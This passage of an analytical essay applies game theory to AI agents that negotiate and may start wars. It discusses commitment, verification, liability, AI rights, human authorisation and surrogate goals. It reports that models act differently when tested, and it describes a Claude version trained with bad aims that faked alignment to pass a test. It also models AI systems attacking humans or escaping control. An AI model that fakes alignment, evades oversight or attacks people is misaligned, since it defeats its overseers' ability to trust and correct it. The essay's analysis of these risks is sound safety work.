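Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight error in observing a commitment removes its advantage. Suppose B is certain that A has deployed an indifferent agent, and B's inspection is wrong 1% of the time. If the inspection shows an ordinary agent, which takes full account of the losses from war, B will assume the result is an error and concede as before. A could therefore deploy an ordinary agent, get the same concession and avoid the wars that an indifferent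 agent might start. B can work this out, so it has no reason to be certain that A's agent is indifferent.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this argument holds only if one ignores equilibria in which players choose at random. If A usually deploys an indifferent agent but sometimes does not, B has to take the result of its inspection into account. They showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium of this kind whose outcome is close to the one under perfect observation when errors are rare.

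Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two views on students in Berlin, who played for small sums of money. One player chose first, and the other received a signal of that choice that was wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time, with 20 pairs at each error rate. When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, the number of first movers who tried to use their advantage rose from 13 to 19 over five rounds. At 10%, it rose from 7 to 14, the same number as in the last round with a perfect signal. The errors seem to have made players cautious at first, but the advantage returned with experience.

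Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, studied many mathematical models of how players learn and found that almost all of them allow the first-mover advantage to disappear. The experiment is better evidence about people, although neither study involved governments or AI agents. Even if an inspection of the delegate is right only 90% of the time, much of the incentive to choose one that does not mind fighting could easily remain.

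Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first mover's choice leaves both players with the same payoffs as if the choice were hidden. If B expects an indifferent agent and will concede anyway, it has no reason to pay for an inspection. But if B does not inspect, A gains nothing from making the agent indifferent. A could offer to pay for the inspection, so a government that is unusually eager to have others inspect its agent may have built the agent to influence them.

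#### Calling off the agent

Schelling held that a commitment has to be irreversible as well as visible. Suppose A shows B an agent that will fight if offered less than 0.7, and B refuses to offer that much. A would then rather accept 0.6 than go to war, so it might secretly tell the agent to back down. If B expects this, showing B the agent achieves nothing. Polo and Tedeschi describe the same problem with contracts that a principal can secretly renegotiate. They found that the commitment can survive if changing the contract wastes money and larger changes waste more.

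An AI agent's instructions are easy to change, so A would need some other way to convince B that A will not interfere. The most convincing way would be to give up the ability to call off the agent. Strategic delegation therefore gives a government a reason to remove the human control that could stop an agent from starting an unwanted war.

### Refusing to make concessions

B does not have to reward A for deploying an indifferent agent. It could submit a program that checks each side's strength and the costs of war to each country, and settles as if both agents counted those costs in full. In the running example, the program would always offer A 0.6. An agent with a k of zero would get no more than an ordinary one. An agent with a k of −0.1 would insist on 0.7, and the resulting war would be worth only 0.4 to A. If A knows this beforehand, it has no reason to deploy either agent.

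Game theorists have shown that visible contracts can support cooperation of this kind. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, proved that when everyone knows the agents' contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium in which every threat is credible. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off. In Polo and Tedeschi's model, each agent's pay can depend on what both agents do. Szentes (2013), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, allows each principal's contract to depend on the other principals' contracts, as B's program would depend on A's.

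However, settlements that give A 0.79 and 0.6 are both Pareto optimal, because neither wastes anything. The theorem of Fershtman and colleagues shows that visible contracts can support a fair peace, but such contracts can also support extortion. Polo and Tedeschi found an even wider range of equilibria, including wasteful ones, in which each side gets at least what it could secure on its own.

#### Whether the refusal is credible

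If A has already deployed an agent that insists on 0.7 and can no longer change it, B's government would rather concede and get 0.3 than fight and get 0.2, and A may be counting on that. B can make its refusal credible only by binding itself in advance to a program that will fight where the government would not. This is also strategic delegation, but unlike A's agent, B's program would settle with an ordinary agent at 0.6, and A can confirm this by reading the program.

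A refusal can therefore deter A only if A sees or expects it before locking in its own agent. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AI systems could make partial commitments early, before they can make more detailed ones. One of its examples is putting strong norms of impartial bargaining in a model specification, a document that sets out how an AI system should behave, and letting others audit it. A developer could do this long before any particular dispute. In the same model, an AI system can also hand its decisions to a successor, so it could itself be the principal that designs a tougher delegate.

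The more A demands, the less the other side has to lose by refusing. In Jackson and Morelli's example, an unbiased country that faces a leader with a bias of 3 loses 10 whether it pays or fights, so refusing leaves it no worse off. If the leader's bias is 2, the country loses 5 by paying and 10 by fighting. A government that wanted its agent to bring in payments reliably would therefore avoid making the agent too aggressive.

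Decision-makers who give little weight to the cost of war can also refuse demands easily. If B's ruler has a k of 0.01, he will not concede more than 0.61, so an indifferent agent could win A at most 0.01 more than 0.6. Governments that count the harm of war in full have the most to fear from such agents. When neither side's decision-makers mind war much, transparency gives them little further reason to choose delegates who mind it even less.

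#### Renegotiating in the open

Two sides that have already built aggressive agents could agree to make them less aggressive. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two firms whose owners can openly rewrite their managers' contracts before competition begins. The paper finds that the owners can then earn at least as much as they would without renegotiation, and possibly the highest joint profit. In the two-firm example, each owner could earn 112.5 instead of 72.

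But the threat in these talks is what would happen without renegotiation. Each government might therefore build a more aggressive agent than it meant to use, to trade it away for a better deal, as countries sometimes build weapons before arms control talks. If the talks failed, the governments would still have these more aggressive agents.

### Telling advantage from other motives

A's agent might have a low k for reasons unrelated to bargaining. Its designers may have forgotten to include civilian losses, or it may faithfully serve a ruler who ignores them. Katz found that contract terms meant only to motivate an agent or share risk with it can also commit the agent in its dealings with others. A government might order its agent to retaliate immediately because humans are too slow to stop a cyber attack. That order could make the agent a tougher negotiator in the same way.

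Human leaders' motives are just as hard to infer, because different motives can lead a country to build the same weapon. Jackson and Morelli noted that their model fits some interpretations of North Korea, where a biased leader of a poor country may obtain payments because a new weapon could sharply improve his chances in a war. They added that North Korea also has a security concern.

A's motive for choosing its agent does not matter if the agent has a k of zero, because B's program offers it 0.6 and it has no reason to refuse. The motive matters if k is negative. Suppose the agent insists on 0.64 and B refuses. If A built the agent to win a better deal, seeing that refusal in time would have deterred A. But if A's ruler would privately gain from fighting, and the agent is only doing what he wants, the refusal leads to a war.

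B therefore has to weigh a small concession against the risk of fighting someone it cannot deter. If B gives in to every such agent, it loses 0.04 compared with settling at 0.6. If it refuses, it loses nothing when A is bargaining for advantage, and 0.2 when A's ruler really wants the war. B should refuse only if it thinks the chance that the ruler wants war is below 20%.

Inspecting the agent would show B what it values, but not why A's government chose those values. B would learn more about that from A's design records, which might show whether the designers considered and rejected a version that counted all of A's losses. A government that built its agent to win concessions would have good reason to hide those records and to make the agent appear to faithfully represent a ruler who wants to fight.

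## Ways to make the decision-maker count the costs

Most of the wars in the earlier examples would not happen if the decision-makers counted the full cost of fighting. Four kinds of proposal try to achieve this by raising k. A fifth instead reduces what a failed negotiation destroys. In the examples below, A again has a 0.6 chance of winning and war costs each side 0.2, of which a shielded decision-maker counts only 0.01.

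### Writing the losses into the agent's aims

The most direct remedy is to build an agent that counts what its principal and other people would lose. If it counted all of its own country's losses, its k would be 0.2 instead of 0.01. If it also counted 0.1 of damage to neighbouring countries, its k would be 0.3.

One side alone can make peace possible in this way. In the earlier example of a first strike, A had a 0.65 chance of winning if it attacked first and a 0.55 chance if B attacked first, and no settlement was safe when k was 0.01 on both sides. If k is 0.2 for A's agent and still 0.01 for B's, any settlement that gives A a share between 0.45 and 0.56 is safe.

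Someone has to decide how many deaths would outweigh a disputed province, and a ruler who cares little about the deaths may choose the number. The number can be rough, though, because peace in this example requires only that the two values of k add up to at least 0.1. A's agent could count half of the true cost and a safe settlement would still exist.

Developers also can't directly specify an AI system's aims. Systems learn their aims through training, as *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* points out, and an aim that fits the designers' intentions in training may not carry over to new conditions. An agent that learned to avoid civilian deaths in border disputes might ignore deaths caused by a cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

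It is harder still to prove to another country what an agent values, because an agent may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Language models became much less willing to start a war when Chupilkin told them that he was testing their alignment. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a more deliberate case, in which researchers at Anthropic trained a version of its Claude model to have bad aims, and the model decided during a test to pretend to be aligned until it had passed.

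How much A needs to prove that its agent minds war depends on what might cause the war. In the earlier example of hidden strength, A gambled on a large demand unless B was at least 94% likely to be strong. Raising A's k to 0.2 while B's stays at 0.01 lowers that threshold to 59%, and A becomes more careful whether or not B can see why. But if the danger is fear of a first strike, B will hold back only if it believes that A will, so A has to convince B that its agent minds war.

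A rule might be easier to check than a set of weights for different kinds of damage. O'Keefe and colleagues, whose work Salib and Goldstein cite, propose training AI agents to be internally motivated to comply with the law. An agent that follows a rule never to attack first doesn't need those weights, but it does need to recognise an attack. This is difficult when the first move is a few lines of code hidden in another country's power grid.

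### Making the principal pay

An employer can influence an employee with a bonus or a fine because the employee has uses for money. An AI agent whose only goal is to capture territory can use money only for that, so a fine changes its decision only if it needs the money to capture more. The penalty has to reach whoever deploys the agent. A deployer who expects to pay for an attack has a reason to change the agent's instructions, and an agent that faithfully serves the deployer will count that payment as a cost.

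Salib and Goldstein describe AI systems under current law as property with no rights or duties of their own, so an injured party has to look for a human or a company to sue. Most of the legal proposals they mention would hold people accountable for misusing AI. One scholar, Gabriel Weil, proposes combining strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even if they were not careless, with punitive damages, which exceed the harm done. These proposals would change the law, and they mainly concern private companies.

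A company can still escape most of the cost if it has little money. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Suppose the company could win a market worth 1 by attacking a rival's computers, and the attack would do damage worth 0.5. If the company owns only 0.05, a court can take no more than that, so raising the damages award to 5 would not increase the company's k.

Governments could therefore require insurance before anyone deploys an agent that can attack. An insurer that might have to pay the full 0.5 would want to inspect the agent and charge more for a reckless one. But if the premium were the same for every agent, insurance would make the problem worse, because an attack would cost the company nothing beyond the premium it had already paid.

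Countries could instead each deposit money with a third party and lose it if they attack first. In the first-strike example, with k at 0.01 on both sides, a deposit of 0.05 from each makes attacking unattractive to both when A's share is between 0.59 and 0.61. This works without making either decision-maker care more about the people who would die. Unlike punishment for losing, which can prolong a war, the deposit does not make defeat any worse.

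If a bank in A's territory held the money A would forfeit for attacking first, A could take it back. If B received the forfeited money, B would gain by staging an attack that appeared to come from A. A neutral holder could give the money to charity instead, but would still have to find out who attacked first.

Courts and neutral banks also have to survive the war. Salib and Goldstein point out that if humans and an AI system signed a contract not to destroy each other, and the AI system broke it and won, no court would be left to sue in. Liability is thus most useful against attacks too small to threaten the institutions that punish them, such as one company's attack on another. It does much less to restrain a government that controls its own courts.

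### Giving AI systems something to lose

An AI system that acts for itself has no principal to sue. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish such a system would achieve little, because under current law it already expects treatment as bad as any punishment. For example, a company whose AI system shares 40% of the company's goals would rather have one that shares 80%, and the law lets the company replace it.

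They model the result as a game between humanity and an AI system with roughly human abilities. If each leaves the other alone, both get 3,000. If both attack, both get 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so they fight even though both would prefer peace.

A right not to be switched off would be a fragile solution. In one version of the game, humans still make the AI system work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans get 3,500. But if they had only 3,999 to share instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI system more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI system might also expect humans to withdraw the right later, since it leaves them with less.

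Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI system could then offer to design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring.

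In the bargaining model, the loss of future trade counts as a cost of war. If an AI system expects future trade with humans to be worth 0.3 of the disputed prize, and war would end that trade, its cost of war, k, rises from 0.01 to 0.31. Trade has this effect even on a system that is made of expendable copies and does not mind the destruction of cities, as long as humans have something to sell it.

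The system also has to care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. That is not always true, because if each trade is worth slightly less to a player than the one before, the total has a limit. The limit exceeds 5,000 only if each trade is worth more than 99.94% of the previous one. With one trade a day, the player would have to value a gain a year from now at about 80% of the same gain today. An agent that cares only about how much money it has by midnight places no value on later trades, so it would attack.

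Even for patient players, mutual attack is an equilibrium as well as peace, because a side that expects an attack does best by attacking. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that passing an AI rights law could help by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

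There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful, though all of it is about humans rather than AI agents. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict.

#### Whether two players are enough

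The basic game has one round and only two players, so it leaves out rival companies, rival governments and AI systems with different aims. Adding repeated trade addresses the one-round limit. Salib and Goldstein defend the use of two players by noting that models of war usually treat a whole country as one player. They add that many copies of an AI system might share the same goals and act together, and that the first such system might discourage investment in others.

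This defence is weaker for the human side. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company gets most of the benefit of shutting down an AI system, while the risk of retaliation falls mainly on everyone else. The company is in the same position as Kant's ruler. Trade with the AI system might be worth far more to humanity than an attack, but the company might still prefer to seize the system's earnings. For the proposal to work, courts and police would have to prevent that.

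#### Whether rights would make AI systems too powerful

An AI system could also spend its earnings on weapons until a war would cost it almost nothing, in which case rights would have lowered its k in the long run. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails against a system that can defeat humans with few losses and has no use for human work. But they think such a system would have to be extremely powerful, because humans about to lose could destroy resources it wanted, and a system better than humans at every task might still gain by leaving the less valuable tasks to them.

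They would also give AI systems duties along with the rights. An AI system with property can pay fines, and a court can match the fine to the offence, which it can't do when the only penalty is deletion. The law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Because buying a weapon may do no immediate harm, the fine would have to reflect how much the weapon would help the system escape control.

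Salib and Goldstein conclude that if giving AI systems rights affects the danger of war, it is more likely to reduce it than increase it. At worst, they argue, rights would delay a war that would otherwise start immediately. Their argument assumes that war is nearly certain without rights. If humans and AI systems would have stayed at peace anyway, making the AI systems richer could create a new danger.

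### Returning the decision to people who would pay

A government could instead have a legislature or a human commander, rather than the agent, decide whether to attack. If A attacks only when both the agent and the legislature agree, the more reluctant of the two decides. An agent with a k of 0.01 could then do little damage by itself as long as the legislators had a k of 0.2. The legislators would also need the power to accept a settlement, or the agent might keep refusing offers they would have taken.

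Legislators may be shielded from the costs too. Members of the US Congress became more willing to support conscription once their own sons were too old for it. If only drones and software do the fighting, nobody's son is at risk, and the legislators' k may be barely higher than the agent's. Legislators could be required to vote on the war and on a tax to pay for it at the same time, since people support a war less when they have to pay for it immediately, but this restores only the financial part of the cost.

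Human approval also takes time, which can tempt an enemy to attack. Suppose A's legislators have a k of 0.2 and B's ruler has a k of 0.01, so any share for A between 0.45 and 0.56 is safe. If waiting for approval reduces A's chance of winning after a surprise attack from 0.55 to 0.4, B will attack if A's share exceeds 0.41. A's legislators would rather attack than accept less than 0.45, so no settlement is safe.

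A could avoid much of this delay by letting the agent defend without asking. The agent could block an intrusion or disconnect a power station within seconds, but would need approval before damaging anything in B. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, draw a similar distinction between controlling which data an AI system can read and controlling what it can do at the moment it acts. Letting the agent defend freely helps less when the only effective defence is to destroy the attacker's weapons. Even where approval is required, a commander who has two minutes to decide and knows only what the agent tells him may approve almost anything.

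### Reducing the damage instead

A surrogate goal is an extra aim that gives an opponent something harmless to threaten. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two business rivals. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it would mind her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and she is as likely as before to get what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, she loses $100 but Bob's business is unharmed.

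The same idea could work between countries. Suppose that A's and B's agents each threaten to destroy the other country's main port, worth 0.2, if their talks fail. If the talks have a 25% chance of failing, each country loses 0.05 on average. Now suppose that each government spends 0.005 on an empty building and makes its agent mind losing the building exactly as much as losing the port. The agents then threaten each other's buildings instead of the ports. They have as much to lose as before, so they make the same demands and the talks still fail 25% of the time, but the ports survive. Each country has spent 0.005 to avoid an average loss of 0.05.

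A surrogate goal does not change the agents' k, so it does not make them any less willing to fight. It also works only for damage that one side threatens to pressure the other. An army that has to destroy a bridge to win a battle, for example, gains nothing by burning an empty building instead.

Alice must also believe that Bob's agent really minds money being burned. Even then, she has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money over making the original threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against his business, but Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this could backfire if Alice didn't understand the arrangement and made the original threat anyway.

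One study tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios that each had an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. Instructing a model to treat the two alike worked much worse than training it to do so. A three-step method worked about as well as training and had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour. The first prompt asked a model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, the second asked it to rewrite this as an ordinary threat, and the third asked it to respond to the rewritten version. The third prompt did not mention the surrogate goal, so the model could not refuse merely because it knew that the threat was harmless. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, a very old model, and the study did not test whether an opponent would switch to the harmless threat.

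#### Improving a game without predicting its outcome

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken, where two players each dare or swerve, to explain why such changes are useful. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. They could agree to toss a coin for who dares, which would give each 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring and refuses the coin toss.

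In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this alone, but it gives the players more to share. They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and base their actual moves on what the papers say. If only player 1 writes "dare", for example, player 2 concedes and player 1 pays player 2 3, so they get 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a weighted lottery determines whether they crash or both swerve, and each gets −2 on average.

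Every payoff has moved halfway towards 5, so the players face the same choice as before and should write down whatever they would have done. Someone who expected 5 still expects 5, and each player loses much less in a clash. The players don't have to agree about who would have won.

This requires both players to make binding commitments before they choose. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a version for programs that can read each other's code. When their original demands would clash, the programs renegotiate to an outcome that is better for both.

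The governments behind the agents may react differently. Each would lose only an empty building if the talks failed, so it would want its agent to make riskier demands and might replace the agent with a tougher one. Talks would then fail more often. This would do little harm as long as both sides attacked only the empty buildings, but the whole benefit would be lost if the losing side went on to attack the real port.

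### Adopting a remedy alone

A government may hesitate to adopt any of these remedies before its rival does. For each remedy, the table shows what the rival would have to verify and what could happen to the government that adopted it first.

| Remedy | What the other side must verify | Risk of going first |
|---|---|---|
| Count the losses in the agent's aims | The agent's aims, if the danger is a first strike | The other side demands more |
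| Liability or a deposit | That the principal will really have to pay | The other side demands more |
| Rights for AI systems | That courts will enforce the rights | An AI system uses its wealth to arm itself |
| Human authorisation | That the agent cannot attack without approval | The other side attacks during the delay |
| Surrogate goal | That the agent minds losing the stand-in | The other side threatens the real target anyway |

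A surrogate goal is the easiest option for a country to adopt alone, because it is the only one that leaves the country's bargaining position unchanged. But it requires a lot of transparency, because the other side has to inspect the agent's aims. A deposit requires much less, since B can confirm without reading any code that a neutral bank holds A's money.

If A alone raises its k from 0.01 to 0.2, and B can see this, a settlement in the middle of the bargaining range gives A about 0.5 instead of 0.6. If both raise it, A still gets 0.6. The two governments could therefore agree to raise k together, in small steps that each can check. If A went first by raising its k to 0.05 and B did not follow, A would lose only 0.02 and could stop there.
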